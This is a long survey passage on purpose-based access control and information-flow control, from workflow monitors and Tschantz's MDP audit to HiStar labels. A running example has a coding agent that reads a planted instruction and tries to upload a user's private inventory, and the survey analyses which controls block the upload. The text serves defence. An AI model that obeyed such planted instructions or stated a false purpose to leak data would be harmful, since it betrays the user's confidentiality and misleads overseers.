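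Let σ be the sequence of steps so far and *r* the next request. The monitor grants *r* only if some continuation σ′ makes σ, *r*, σ′ a complete run that satisfies all the rules. Suppose Bob, an employee, asks to start an interview, and the student and Bob's employer both permit him to read the student's profile. If a colleague, Adam, can do the search, the monitor grants the request. If Bob is the only employee with the necessary rights, the monitor refuses this first step, because the company could never finish the job for which Bob would be reading the profile.

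In the worst case, the time needed to look ahead grows exponentially with the number of rules about who may do which task and with the rules on the order of tasks. With 50 employees and the example's two rules about who does what, the monitor might have to consider 50² = 2,500 assignments of people, multiplied by a factor for the workflow itself. It has to solve the problem again at each new request because the student may have made an unexpected choice.

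Tying the purpose to a workflow makes lying considerably harder. An employee who is curious about a student's grades cannot obtain them just by typing "job hunting". The employee has to reach the right step of a real process, and the student has to agree to release the transcripts. But the employee could record an interview that never took place, or use transcripts obtained in a proper job search for something else. The person who defines the workflows could also assign the purpose "treatment" to a process that serves marketing. Jafari and colleagues suggest showing the definitions to auditors or even publishing them to customers, which would help expose such a false assignment.

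A purpose may also need to be specific to a single case. A customer who gives a bookshop an address for delivery means the delivery of their own book, not deliveries in general. Jafari and colleagues point out that neither their model nor any earlier work they knew of captures this distinction. They propose tying the permission to one run of the delivery workflow, but leave the details to future research.

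Majedi and Barker (2021), in *The Privacy Policy Permission Model*, likewise treat a purpose as an ordered set of tasks, but they use it to diagram privacy policies and do not yet enforce them. All these methods require someone to describe the workflow in advance, which is reasonable for a hospital's admissions or a company's invoices. An agent that chooses each step after reading the result of the last one has no such workflow.

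### Legal judgements as inputs

Van Binsbergen and colleagues bring the comparison closer to the law. They translate parts of the GDPR into rules that a computer can apply, and leave the judgements about a particular case to privacy experts. A person who wants to process data states an action and a purpose, and the system authorises the request if it can construct an argument that the processing is lawful. In simplified form, this requires that:

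- the action is necessary for the stated purpose;
- the purpose is specific enough for the people concerned to understand what will happen to their data;
- the organisation has a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for the same purpose, for a broader one that includes it, or for one with which it is compatible.

In their example, a company has a contract to deliver goods to a customer, Bob. It may use his record to print an invoice, because an expert has recorded that this is necessary for the delivery. A request to print a personalised offer fails, because nobody has recorded that making an offer is compatible with delivering goods. The request would succeed if that statement were added. The company could instead ask Bob to consent to "making a personalised offer". Consent to "marketing" would not work, because the experts have not classed that purpose as specific enough.

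The employee can give a false purpose for the request, and the organisation's own experts can enter false judgements. Van Binsbergen and colleagues note that a malicious user could declare all purposes compatible or all actions necessary, so audits by privacy authorities remain essential. The system helps auditors by recording the judgements behind each authorisation. An authority can then dispute the claim that an offer is compatible with a delivery, instead of working out from the company's software why it printed the offer. The approach still needs testing in real organisations, and it is unclear how willing privacy experts would be to enter so many judgements.

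### Purpose declarations in operating systems

Checks inside a database protect the data only from people who go through the database. Agrawal and colleagues note that Mallory, with superuser rights, could read the database's files directly through the operating system. They suggest encrypting the files, though this would slow access somewhat. The operating system itself could also take purpose into account.

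Apple's operating systems required stated purposes in a limited way long before current AI agents, and still do. An iPhone app that uses the camera must include a purpose string, a sentence in which the developer explains why. The system shows this sentence to the user when it asks for permission, and terminates the app if the sentence is missing. Apple's reviewers can also reject an app whose explanation is vague or misleading.

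iOS checks only that a purpose string exists. The reviewers and the user judge whether it is true, usually before the app has used the camera. Once the user agrees, iOS decides access based on the app's identity and the kind of resource. If a developer wrote "to scan receipts" and the app also films the room, iOS has no rule that connects the stated purpose with the recording. An indicator light on the screen shows that the camera is on, but not what the app is using it for.

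Apple introduced a second kind of declaration for what it calls required-reason APIs. Apps need these functions for ordinary work but could misuse them for fingerprinting, which is recognising a device by its combination of technical details. They include functions that return the free disk space, the dates of files and the time since the device last started. For each group of functions, the developer must choose from Apple's list of approved reasons and record the choice in a file called a privacy manifest. One approved reason for reading the time since start-up is to measure the time between events in the app.

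Since May 2024, Apple's App Store has refused new apps and updates that use these functions without declaring a reason. Developers choose from a fixed list of reasons, which leaves less room for vagueness than a free sentence and lets software check the declarations on upload. That check establishes only that the developer chose an approved reason. A developer who lies risks rejection or removal from the store if Apple finds out, but iOS doesn't prevent the misuse, because the app states no reason when it calls a function and iOS returns the answer regardless. Some systems for agents use similar manifests, with stricter checks while the agent runs.

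In *rgpdOS*, Tchana, Berger and colleagues (2022) present a more ambitious research design from France, an operating system meant to make every application comply with the GDPR (RGPD in French) with only minimal changes to its code. They argue that compliance is very hard for companies whose applications are older than the law, and that penalties can reach 4 per cent of turnover.

To enforce purpose limitation, an operating system of this kind has to record the purposes that apply to each piece of personal data and the purpose of each program that processes it, then compare them whenever a program requests the data. This has a clear advantage over Apple's declarations, because the comparison can happen at every access, and over a check in each application, because programmers cannot forget to include it.

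Someone still has to state what each program is for, and the operating system can't easily verify the answer, for reasons Van Binsbergen and colleagues explain. Software has no purposes of its own, and its designers and users may have reasons to misrepresent what it is for. Reading the source code shows what a program could do with the data, including things it may never do in practice. Testing the program from outside can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. Even an honest developer may be wrong about a program that contains a bug. These systems can compare two labels without settling what would make a claim about purpose true.

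### The two tasks with a purpose added

We can apply the model to the agent that works under Maria's account. In task 1 she wants it to publish the inventory, and in task 2 only the test report. In the first case, the tests do not need the inventory, so Maria labels the inventory file with AIP = {Publish inventory} and leaves PIP empty. "Publish test report" is neither above nor below "Publish inventory" in the purpose tree.

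In task 2, the agent reads a planted instruction to upload the inventory and tries to open the file. The result depends on who supplies the access purpose:

| Who supplies the purpose | Purpose in task 1 | Purpose in task 2, after the planted instruction | Decision on opening the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | The same in both tasks |
| The agent, at each access | Publish inventory | Publish inventory | Allow in both tasks |
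| Maria, before the run | Publish inventory | Publish test report | Allow in task 1, refuse in task 2 |

If the agent supplies the purpose, adding it as a fourth input to D doesn't help in this case. The agent has mistaken the planted instruction for its task, so it states "Publish inventory", and D receives the same four inputs in both runs. A planted instruction could also specify which purpose to state. Checking the role doesn't help either, because the agent acts for Maria, who is allowed to publish her inventory.

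If Maria records the purpose before the run and the agent cannot change it, D receives different inputs and can return the answers she would want. The system must attach her purpose to the agent's process and to every process it starts, including any scripts. The operating system then only has to compare the file's label with a purpose the attacker could not influence. It does not need to detect the planted instruction or understand the agent's reasoning.

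A purpose stated by the agent can catch some honest errors. If the agent opens the inventory by mistake while looking for the test report, it will state "Publish test report" and the system will refuse access. The stated purpose also gives an investigator a record of what the agent took its task to be. It gives no protection when the agent is wrong about the task itself or would state a false purpose to complete it.

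Maria's recorded purpose also has to be narrow enough to distinguish the two tasks. "Publishing" covers both, just as "delivery" covers every customer's address. Most users will not choose from a tree of purposes each time they ask an agent for something, so software would have to turn a request like "publish only the test report" into a label. If a language model does this, it should use only Maria's request and create the label before the agent reads anything someone else could have written.

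The case is again harder when the tests do use the inventory. The file's label must then also allow "Run tests", so the agent may read the inventory during task 2 and can then send its contents to the code host. Maria's purpose is correct and the agent has not altered it, but the compliance test applied only to reading the file.

Separate workflow steps for testing and publishing would help only as much as separate processes did earlier, because the test report could still leak inventory records. Byun and Li state that they do not address such information flows. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Purpose-Based Access Policy on Provenance and Data Algebra*, derive the allowed purposes of a piece of data from the record of how it was produced, which could in principle extend the inventory's restrictions to the report. The system would first need a record that the tests had read the inventory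 before they wrote the report.

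## Testing whether an action was for a purpose

Databases and workflow monitors that compare purposes need somebody to say beforehand what each action is for. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes a definition of when such a statement is true. Under this definition, an action is for a purpose if the actor chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The same researchers revised their account in a 2012 conference paper, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, which adds a working program and a survey.

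The definition depends on what the actor was planning. A privacy rule states the authorised purpose, and an auditor checks whether the actor's behaviour could have come from a plan for that purpose. The auditor relies on behaviour because a hospital, for example, can record what its doctors do but cannot inspect their reasoning. The check happens after the event because, as Datta (2014) explains in *Privacy through Accountability*, there is often too little information at the time of access to decide what the access is for.

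### Which actions belong to a plan

Suppose a physician works at a hospital and also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays for bone damage with a new technique. He X-rays a patient and sends the medical record to his practice. The hospital allows this for treatment. But he also earns money from the referral, so an auditor wants to know why he sent the record.

The order of his actions matters. If he had sent the record before taking the X-ray, the referral could not have been for treatment, because the practice can do nothing without an X-ray. Even a referral made on the way to a diagnosis may not have been for treatment, because sending the record contributed nothing if the X-ray already showed the problem clearly.

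Tschantz and colleagues require that an action taken for a purpose not be redundant. An action is redundant if the same sequence without it would achieve the goal just as well. This condition comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causes and is weaker than requiring the action to be necessary, which would be too strict. For example, a physician may need either a specialist's opinion or an MRI scan to make a diagnosis. Neither is strictly necessary, since the other would do, but whichever he chooses is still for the diagnosis.

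The definition also has to cover purposes that can only be achieved to a degree and actions that fail. A company never finishes marketing, so it can only do more or less of it. A physician who orders a test to make a diagnosis has still ordered it for that purpose, even if the test fails.

### A purpose as a reward function

To make this precise, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choices with uncertain results. It has five parts, written ⟨S, A, t, r, γ⟩:

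- S is the set of states the actor's surroundings can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- t(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′.
- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones.

The reward function r represents the purpose by assigning a number to how much each action advances it in each state. Treatment and profit have different reward functions, but the rest of the hospital model stays the same.

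A strategy σ assigns one action to every state. Its value from state *s* is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of what follows:

V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Let V\*(s) be the highest value that any strategy can achieve from *s*. The value of taking a particular action *a* now and acting as well as possible afterwards is:

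Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ t(s, a)(s′) · V\*(s′)

A strategy is optimal if it always chooses an action with Q\*(s, a) = V\*(s).

Discounting excludes useless actions that delay a reward, but not useless actions after the last reward, because these don't reduce the total reward. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called "stop", which earns nothing and ends all activity. An optimal strategy is non-redundant if no other optimal strategy does the same things and stops sooner. They prove that an optimal strategy is non-redundant exactly when Q\*(s, a) is greater than 0 whenever it chooses an action a other than "stop" in a state s. At least one strategy always meets this condition.

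### The physician's choices in numbers

The model of the physician's situation has six states:

| State | Situation | What the physician can usefully do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | No X-ray yet | Take the X-ray | s₂ with probability 0.9, s₄ with probability 0.1 |
| s₂ | The X-ray shows the problem | Diagnose, or send the record first | Diagnosing earns 12 and leads to s₆; sending leads to s₃ |
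| s₃ | As s₂, but he has sent the record | Diagnose | Earns 12, leads to s₆ |
| s₄ | The X-ray is not enough | Send the record | s₅ with probability 0.8, s₆ with probability 0.2 |
| s₅ | The outside test has found the problem | Diagnose | Earns 12, leads to s₆ |
| s₆ | Nothing left to do | Stop | Stays in s₆ |

The rewards here are for treatment, so only a diagnosis earns anything. Tschantz and colleagues leave γ open, but 0.9 will do as an illustration. The values are then:

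- V\*(s₂) = V\*(s₃) = V\*(s₅) = 12
- V\*(s₄) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64
- V\*(s₁) = 0.9 × (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8.64) ≈ 10.50

The best plan for treatment is to take the X-ray, diagnose at once if possible, and send the record only if the X-ray is not enough.

In the first log, the physician takes the X-ray, reaches s₂, sends the record anyway and then diagnoses. Sending the record from s₂ is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while diagnosing immediately is worth 12. No optimal plan for treatment includes this referral, because 12γ is always less than 12. If the rule allows referrals only for treatment, the physician has broken it.

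In the second log, the X-ray leads to s₄. The physician sends the record, the outside test succeeds and he makes a diagnosis. A physician planning only for treatment would have taken the same actions.

But sending the record also increased his income. To model profit, Tschantz and colleagues give a reward of 9 for sending the record from s₂ or s₄ and 0 for everything else. They state that the whole second log and the whole treatment strategy then fit profit too. This is not quite right by their own definitions. A physician interested only in that profit would stop after sending the record, since the diagnosis earns him nothing, and he would also send it from s₂. Only the first two actions, taking the X-ray and sending the record, fit both purposes. The problem they describe is still real, because if a diagnosis brought even a small fee, all of the second log would fit profit as well as treatment.

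Both logs contain the same three actions in the same order and differ only in what the X-ray showed. An auditor who sees the actions but not the X-ray result cannot tell the violation from proper care.

### The audit test

Let B(ℓ) be the set of all behaviours (sequences of states and actions) that could have produced the log ℓ. Let N(p) be the set of all behaviours that an optimal, non-redundant plan for purpose *p* could produce. The auditor asks whether the two sets have nothing in common:

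B(ℓ) ∩ N(p) = ∅ ?

B(ℓ) is the set of behaviours consistent with the log ℓ, and N(*p*) is the set of behaviours that planning for purpose *p* could produce. If the two sets have no behaviour in common, the actor was not planning for *p*. With a complete log, B(ℓ) contains just one behaviour. If the log omits what the X-ray showed, B(ℓ) contains both of the physician's possible behaviours. One of them belongs to N(treatment), so the auditor cannot prove whether the physician was planning for treatment.

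The algorithm assumes a complete log. It first makes sure that the logged behaviour is possible in the model and calculates V\* for every state. It then makes two checks on each logged action:

1. If Q\*(s, a) < V\*(s), the action was not the best available, and the behaviour does not fit the purpose.
2. If Q\*(s, a) ≤ 0 and the action is not "stop", the action was redundant, and again the behaviour does not fit.

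| Log | Action and state | Q\* | V\* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Take the X-ray in s₁ | 10.50 | 10.50 | Passes |
| First | Send the record in s₂ | 10.80 | 12 | Fails the first check |
| Second | Take the X-ray in s₁ | 10.50 | 10.50 | Passes |
| Second | Send the record in s₄ | 8.64 | 8.64 | Passes |
| Second | Diagnose in s₅ | 12 | 12 | Passes |

The 2011 version first checks for redundancy. It then tests optimality by solving a second MDP that heavily penalizes any departure from the logged actions, and comparing the results.

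Solving large models exactly is slow, so the program that Tschantz and colleagues wrote estimates V\* and allows for the error. It reports a mismatch only when the exact algorithm would also report one, but it misses some. Their longer report, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, says that the program never detects an action that is redundant but otherwise harmless to the plan. Sending the record after the diagnosis is one such action, and that disclosure matters a great deal to the patient. An auditor could probably detect these actions by giving every disclosure a small penalty in the model.

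### Why an audit can refute a purpose but hardly ever confirm it

The meaning of the test result depends on whether the rule allows only certain purposes or forbids certain purposes. HIPAA lets a hospital use records only for certain purposes. Yahoo's 2010 privacy policy said that the company did not use the content of email for marketing. To follow a rule that forbids a purpose, a company only has to ignore that purpose when planning, not work against it.

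| Rule | Purpose the auditor tests | If no possible behaviour fits it | If some possible behaviour fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Treatment | The actor broke the rule | Inconclusive |
| Not for profit | Profit | The actor kept the rule | Inconclusive |

The test is conclusive only when the behaviour does not fit the purpose tested. A mismatch proves that an only-for rule was violated and that a not-for rule was followed. A fit proves neither, because the same behaviour may also fit another purpose, as it does in the physician's second log. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with an only-for rule, since in any realistic case some other purpose is likely to explain the same actions. A more detailed log does not help if the plans for two purposes contain the same steps.

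They regard this as a small loss, because if the physician's behaviour fits treatment, the patient gets the right treatment even if the physician was thinking about money. That is reasonable when all the harm lies in the logged actions, but less so when the harm comes later and elsewhere. For example, the log would show nothing wrong if a nurse opened a neighbour's file exactly when treatment required it and later gossiped about what it said.

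For not-for rules, an auditor can narrow the search to behaviour that fits the forbidden purpose but no allowed one. The physician's referral in the first log deserves a closer look because it fits profit and not treatment. The second log does not, because the physician could always point to the patient's needs. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". They advise against a similar extra search under only-for rules, where it would mostly add cases the auditor could never prove.

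A hospital can instead remove the second motive by forbidding physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or by requiring a second opinion before they do. Such rules sometimes block a referral that would have been good for the patient, but nobody has to work out why a physician wanted to make it.

### How people judge purpose

Some earlier methods seem to assume that an action is for a purpose only if it advances that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues used a survey to test this view against their own. Each participant read four versions of a story about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The case worker's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to reduce the hospital's costs, and the specialist either succeeded or failed in treating the patient. The hospital's policy allowed such sharing only for treatment.

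The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.50 each. They received 207 completed surveys. They excluded 20 people who gave two or more wrong answers to simple questions about what the stories said, which left 187. The participants judged whether the case worker had obeyed the policy as follows:

| Case worker's goal | Treatment | Obeyed | Did not obey | Don't know |
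|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 182 (97%) | 3 (2%) | 2 (1%) |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 177 (95%) | 8 (4%) | 2 (1%) |
| Reduce costs | Succeeded | 45 (24%) | 133 (71%) | 9 (5%) |
| Reduce costs | Failed | 31 (17%) | 147 (79%) | 9 (5%) |

The goal affected people's judgments far more than the outcome did. When the goal was to treat the patient, nearly everyone thought the case worker had obeyed the policy, even if the treatment failed. When the goal was to save money, success raised the share who saw no violation from 17 to 24 per cent, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.027), so a minority seems to give some weight to the outcome.

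Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that the stories describe the case worker's plan explicitly, which may have encouraged people to think about plans. All four versions also concern the same kind of disclosure. One of the ten participants in a pilot study argued that the record still went to the specialist for treatment even when the goal was to cut costs, because sending records would not save money by itself.

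The survey supports the definition of purpose much more than it supports the audit. Its participants read the case worker's goal in the story. A real auditor has only the case worker's behaviour, which was the same in all four stories.

### What earlier methods take for granted

On this account, every method of enforcing a purpose needs the set N(p). Earlier methods rely on someone's intuition to decide which behaviours belong in it, and they differ in how accurately they can represent the set.

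Tschantz and colleagues show that role checks, such as that of Byun and colleagues, represent N(p) exactly only in a special case. There must be a set of actions A′ such that every sequence of actions from A′, in any states, is for the purpose:

N(p) = (S × A′)\*

The star here means "any finite sequence". The physician's hospital does not fit this pattern, because sending the record is for treatment in s₄ but not in s₂. A role must either allow both referrals or forbid both. Allowing both may be sensible in a hospital, where refusing a record in an emergency could be dangerous, but an audit must then find the abuses.

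Katia Hayati and Martín Abadi proposed labelling each input with the purposes it may serve and each piece of code with the purpose it works for. Before the program runs, the compiler rejects it if data can reach code with a purpose the input's label doesn't allow. Unlike a role check, this method tracks data through a program. But like a role check, it always allows or always forbids each use of the data by a piece of code, regardless of the circumstances in which the code runs.

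Workflows come closer to capturing an action's purpose because they can represent the order and context of actions. However, according to Tschantz and colleagues, Jafari's earlier joint work gives no formal way to decide which workflows serve a purpose, and it seems to count only those that succeed. The survey suggests that this is too strict. In *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies*, Jafari (2013) later developed a language for stating purposes in terms of workflows and a reference monitor to enforce them. The planning model could complement this approach by justifying the workflows that such a monitor takes as given.

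Audits based on the planning account find a wrongful disclosure only after it has happened. De Masellis and colleagues, whose monitor checks each step in advance, criticise available proposals for defining purposes ambiguously or for not enforcing policies while the work is under way. An MDP removes much of the ambiguity, but it does not by itself prevent wrongful disclosures.

### Actors who plan badly

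The test compares people with a perfect planner. An honest physician who overlooks the best treatment therefore fails it and looks like a violator. Under a rule that forbids acting for profit, someone who pursues profit incompetently wrongly passes, because their actions do not fit the optimal plan for profit.

Tschantz and colleagues accept that their standard is unrealistically high for people, but reply that a false alarm at least shows where an employee could plan better. For not-for rules, they suggest also examining behaviour that somewhat advances the forbidden purpose and fits no allowed purpose. More generally, they argue that a better model of human planning could replace the MDP without changing the definition, but they knew of no complete theory of how people plan with limited time and knowledge.

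The first reply is weak if someone can lose their job over an alarm. It also means that a "proof" of a violation is only as reliable as the assumption that the actor plans optimally. This hardly matters in the physician's first log, where the referral was clearly unnecessary, but in a close decision between two tests, a small error in the auditor's numbers could make good care look like a violation.

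### Actors with several purposes

People usually have more than one purpose, which the account can handle if they plan for one purpose after another. Suppose Yahoo, which has promised not to contact children for marketing, renames its games site because the new name is easier to market. It then tells all the site's users, including children, about the change so that they can find the site. Tschantz and colleagues say this message is for customer service, because although marketing led to the new name, the company did not consider marketing when it decided to send the message. But an auditor would have to know where one decision ended and the next began, and the company has an obvious interest in saying the two were separate.

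Planning for two purposes at once is harder. In another of their examples, a man from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. If he had only one trip, he would drive, because driving is cheaper. He doesn't have time to drive to both cities, so he flies to both, and it is hard to say which flight is for which purpose.

A natural test is whether he would have taken a flight without one of the purposes, but it leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. Without the meeting he would have driven to Washington, so the flight there seems to be partly for the meeting. By the same reasoning, the flight to New York is partly for the lecture, and the conference that invited him should help pay for it. Tschantz and colleagues offer no full solution. They suggest that the flight to Washington is for the lecture, under the constraint that he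 must also be able to attend the meeting, and that people do not plan by adding up a weighted score for all their purposes.

### Access and use

An auditor can see that a record was opened, but not which facts in it were used. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013) extends its three authors' earlier account to this problem. Its example is an advertising network that promises not to use visitors' gender for marketing. The network may still open database records that include gender, because it needs other information in them.

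The network has three advertisements. The first has a value of 9 when shown to a woman and 3 when shown to a man, the second has a value of 7 for everyone, and the third has a value of 3 for a woman and 9 for a man. If women and men are equally common, the expected value without considering gender is (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 for the first or third advertisement and 7 for the second, so a network that ignores gender should show everyone the second. If it shows women the first and men the third, its behaviour does not fit a plan that ignores gender.

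Tschantz and colleagues define keeping the promise in two ways. The "cognitive" definition requires the network to plan as if it could not tell women from men. The "behaviorist" definition requires only that its actions match such a plan. Their audit uses the behaviorist definition because an auditor cannot observe the planning. A network that looked at gender and then showed everyone the second advertisement would therefore pass the audit.

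### The cost of a model, and an open-ended computer task

An auditor needs both a log and a model that includes everything the actor could have done instead, with probabilities and rewards. Tschantz and colleagues tried this for a physician who has access to a regional store of medical records and can read a patient's record in advance or study medical literature that helps with all patients. In their model, the physician remembers only the last few actions.

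| Actions remembered | States | Possible transitions | Time for one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 1,088 | 1.3 to 27 seconds |
| 3 | 625 | 16,250 | 261 seconds to 70 minutes |

By the same formula, remembering four actions would need 7,776 states and 287,712 transitions. The tests ran unoptimised code on a small laptop, so a modern computer would be much faster, but the number of states and transitions grows steeply with each additional action remembered.

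The researchers used the program to find out when reading a record would count as being for treatment. If a given patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next to see the physician, reading the record must improve that patient's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. At 1 in 100, the figure is about 97. A hospital could turn this result into a simple rule against reading the records of patients who are unlikely to come, so physicians would not have to do the calculation themselves. The calculation happens once, in advance, and does not depend on how well any particular physician plans.

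For Maria's coding agent, the test gives different results for the same action depending on the task. In task 1, the reward comes from publishing the inventory, so sending it passes. In task 2, the reward comes only from publishing the test report. Sending the inventory first would delay that reward and fail the first check, while sending it afterwards would be redundant and fail the second. The main difficulty is that Maria has to specify the purpose and the log has to show which file the agent sent. If the log shows only that some data went to the code host, there is no way to tell from it whether the agent sent the data for the assigned task.

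This works because the task is tiny. If Maria instead asked the agent to find out why a test fails in a project with 30 files, the model would need 2³⁰ states, more than a billion, just to record which files the agent has opened. Including the files' contents would take even more. A good programmer opens many files that turn out to be irrelevant, and opening them is still for the purpose if they had a reasonable chance of helping. To tell a sensible search from snooping, the auditor would therefore also need a believable probability that each unopened file explains the failure.

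The algorithm can also fail on retries, because it assumes that a strategy always takes the same action in the same state. If a download fails and the agent tries another server, the log shows two different actions in what may be the same state, and the algorithm rejects the log as impossible. The auditor can avoid this by including each failed attempt in the state, but that makes the model even larger.

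Tschantz and colleagues recognise that building such models is difficult and call for methods that do not need a complete one. They also suggest that an organisation could use purpose more modestly, as a guide for writing concrete rules, such as a ban on referrals to one's own practice, and enforce those directly. The planning model would help the organisation judge whether the rules serve the purpose well.

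## Controlling where data goes instead of why it was read

For Maria's second task, a rule that nothing from the inventory may reach the code host would serve her purpose. The agent could still read the file for the tests, but the rule would block the upload regardless of what caused it.

Information-flow control (IFC) labels data with its sensitivity or origin. It uses these labels to control where the data may go after a process has read it.

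### Labels and the lattice

Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access control checks each access separately and ignores the paths information can take through a series of permitted accesses. Her model labels every object, whether a file, a program variable or a user. Information flows from *a* to *b* whenever information in *a* affects the value of *b*, so a sum or summary of the data counts as a flow, as does a copy.

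The labels have an order. A ⊑ B means that information with label A may flow into an object with label B, because B is at least as restrictive. The join, A ⊔ B, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both A and B. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in *b*, the flow is permitted only if

L(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(aₙ) ⊑ L(b)

Denning describes an example system with medical, financial and criminal records, where each label is a set of these categories. A summary that draws on a medical and a financial record has the label {medical, financial}, and it may go only to objects whose labels include both. Data labeled {medical} may not flow to an object labeled {financial}, or the reverse. The single scale of secrecy in the Bell-LaPadula rules is a special case, in which any two labels can be compared.

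The order must also be transitive. If a system lets a program copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, it must also permit a direct copy from *a* to *c*, because otherwise a program could get around the ban by going through *b*. Checking each step then covers every chain of steps, as in the Bell-LaPadula proof. A finite set of labels with such an order, a join for every pair and a lowest label is a lattice.

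An object's label can be fixed, or it can change with the contents. If a process tries to write secret data to a public file, a system with fixed labels has to refuse the write, while a system with changing labels can allow it and make the file secret. Changing labels are more convenient but harder to make secure.

### Flows that involve no copying

The difficulty appears in a program of two lines:

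```
b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

Suppose that *a* is secret and is either 0 or 1, while *b* is public. A program sets *b* to 1, then sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. At the end *b* equals *a*, although no statement copies *a* to *b*. Denning calls this an implicit flow. It occurs even when *a* is 1 and the program skips the second assignment, because anyone who knows the program and sees that *b* is still 1 can infer that *a* is 1.

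Noninterference is the property that rules out such leaks. Write s₁ =ᴸ s₂ if two states agree on all public data. A program P satisfies noninterference if, for all starting states,

s₁ =ᴸ s₂ implies P(s₁) =ᴸ P(s₂)

Changing only the secrets must never change the public results. The two-line program violates this requirement because two starting states that differ only in *a* end with different values of *b*.

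J. S. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that Denning describes, deals with the problem by also labelling the program's current position. Inside the `if`, that position is as secret as *a*, so the machine skips the assignment to the public variable *b*. *b* then stays at 1 in both cases and reveals nothing about *a*. This works only if *b* has a fixed label. If the machine instead raised *b*'s label when it made the assignment, *b* would become secret when *a* is 0 but remain public, with the value 1, when *a* is 1.

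An agent can leak information in the same way. If it uploads a report only when the inventory lists more than 100 servers, anyone watching the code host learns something about the inventory from whether a report arrives. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) consider noninterference too strict for agents because in practice it would forbid almost any action with public effects after an action that might have read a secret. They settle for explicit secrecy, which requires only that the public effects of a given sequence of tool calls do not depend on secret data. The choice of calls may still reveal something about that data.

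### Labels in Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

Several research projects applied these ideas to whole operating systems in the 2000s. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) describes Asbestos, which gives each process two labels. The send label, S, represents the sensitive data the process may already hold, and the receive label, R, represents the most sensitive data it may accept. In simplified form, process P may send a message to process Q only if S(P) ⊑ R(Q). When the message arrives, the kernel replaces S(Q) with S(Q) ⊔ S(P).

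Files and network connections work through the same messages. If a process reads Maria's private file, the file server marks its reply with a label for her data, which raises the process's send label. The process can then no longer write to another user's terminal, because that terminal's receive label does not admit Maria's data. Passing the contents through a third process doesn't avoid this restriction, because the third process acquires the label too.

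HiStar, described in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (2006) by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, labels every object in the kernel, including threads, stretches of memory and devices such as the network card. The kernel sets each label when it creates the object, and only threads can change their labels afterwards. A thread may raise its label, up to a set limit, to read more sensitive data, but it can then no longer write to anything less sensitive.

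Zeldovich and colleagues demonstrate this with ClamAV, a virus scanner of more than 40,000 lines of code. The scanner has to read all of a user's files, and a companion program has to fetch virus definitions from the internet. On Linux, a scanner under an attacker's control could pass private data to the companion program in many ways. On HiStar, a 110-line program called `wrap` starts the scanner with a label that prevents it and any program it starts from sending anything to the network or to the companion program. The scanner can report only to `wrap`, which passes the result to the user. The privacy of the files then depends on `wrap` and the kernel, not on the scanner.

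Covert channels remain, since a scanner could still signal to unlabelled programs by varying how heavily it uses the processor. Labels can also leak information. When a message automatically raises the recipient's label, as in Asbestos, the recipient may be blocked from sending messages to others, and the missing messages reveal information as the skipped assignment does.

Krohn and Tromer argue that Asbestos inherently allows leaks of this general kind at high speed. They prove noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume, a later system in which a process's label changes only when that process requests it. Flume was also easier to adopt because it added flow control to the ordinary processes, files and sockets of Linux, whereas Asbestos and HiStar were new operating systems.

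### Who may lift a label

Any useful system has to release some of the information it protects. The virus scanner has to report something to the user, and in task 1 Maria wants the inventory published. Declassification, the authorised removal or lowering of a label, allows such releases. In older military systems it was a special privilege of certain users and was not part of the main security model.

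Asbestos and HiStar let more processes declassify data, but limit each one to particular categories. Any process can create a new category of label, which gives it the right to declassify data in that category, and it can pass that right on, much like a capability. Efstathopoulos and colleagues use this in a web server where a few programs may make users' data public, for instance to show a profile. An attacker who takes over such a program can leak the data of the users the program is acting for, but not anyone else's.

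Declassification requires a judgement about purpose. Even if a system tracks flows perfectly, the rule that protects the inventory in task 2 also blocks task 1, so somebody has to decide that Maria wants this release. In HiStar, the programmer of `wrap` has already decided that a user who starts a virus scan wants to read the result. The kernel checks that `wrap` owns the category, not whether the user wants the release.

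A fixed filter still depends on someone's judgement about what people want to publish and whether it is harmless. For example, a small trusted program could read the test report and release only the numbers of passed and failed tests. That would work well for task 2, and it would prevent a failing test from publishing inventory records. But whoever wrote the filter made the judgement in advance, and only for those two numbers. If Maria next asks for the error messages as well, someone has to make a new judgement.

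The agent also can't safely hold the right to declassify, because after reading a planted instruction it would use that right to release the inventory. Costa and colleagues describe a partial solution called robust declassification, in which an agent may send confidential data to someone not normally allowed to read it only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision to send. They reason that such a release can be assumed intentional. This is a sensible protection against planted instructions, but it treats the trustworthiness of the agent's data as evidence of what the user wanted. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a model can misread the user's intentions even when all its data is trustworthy.

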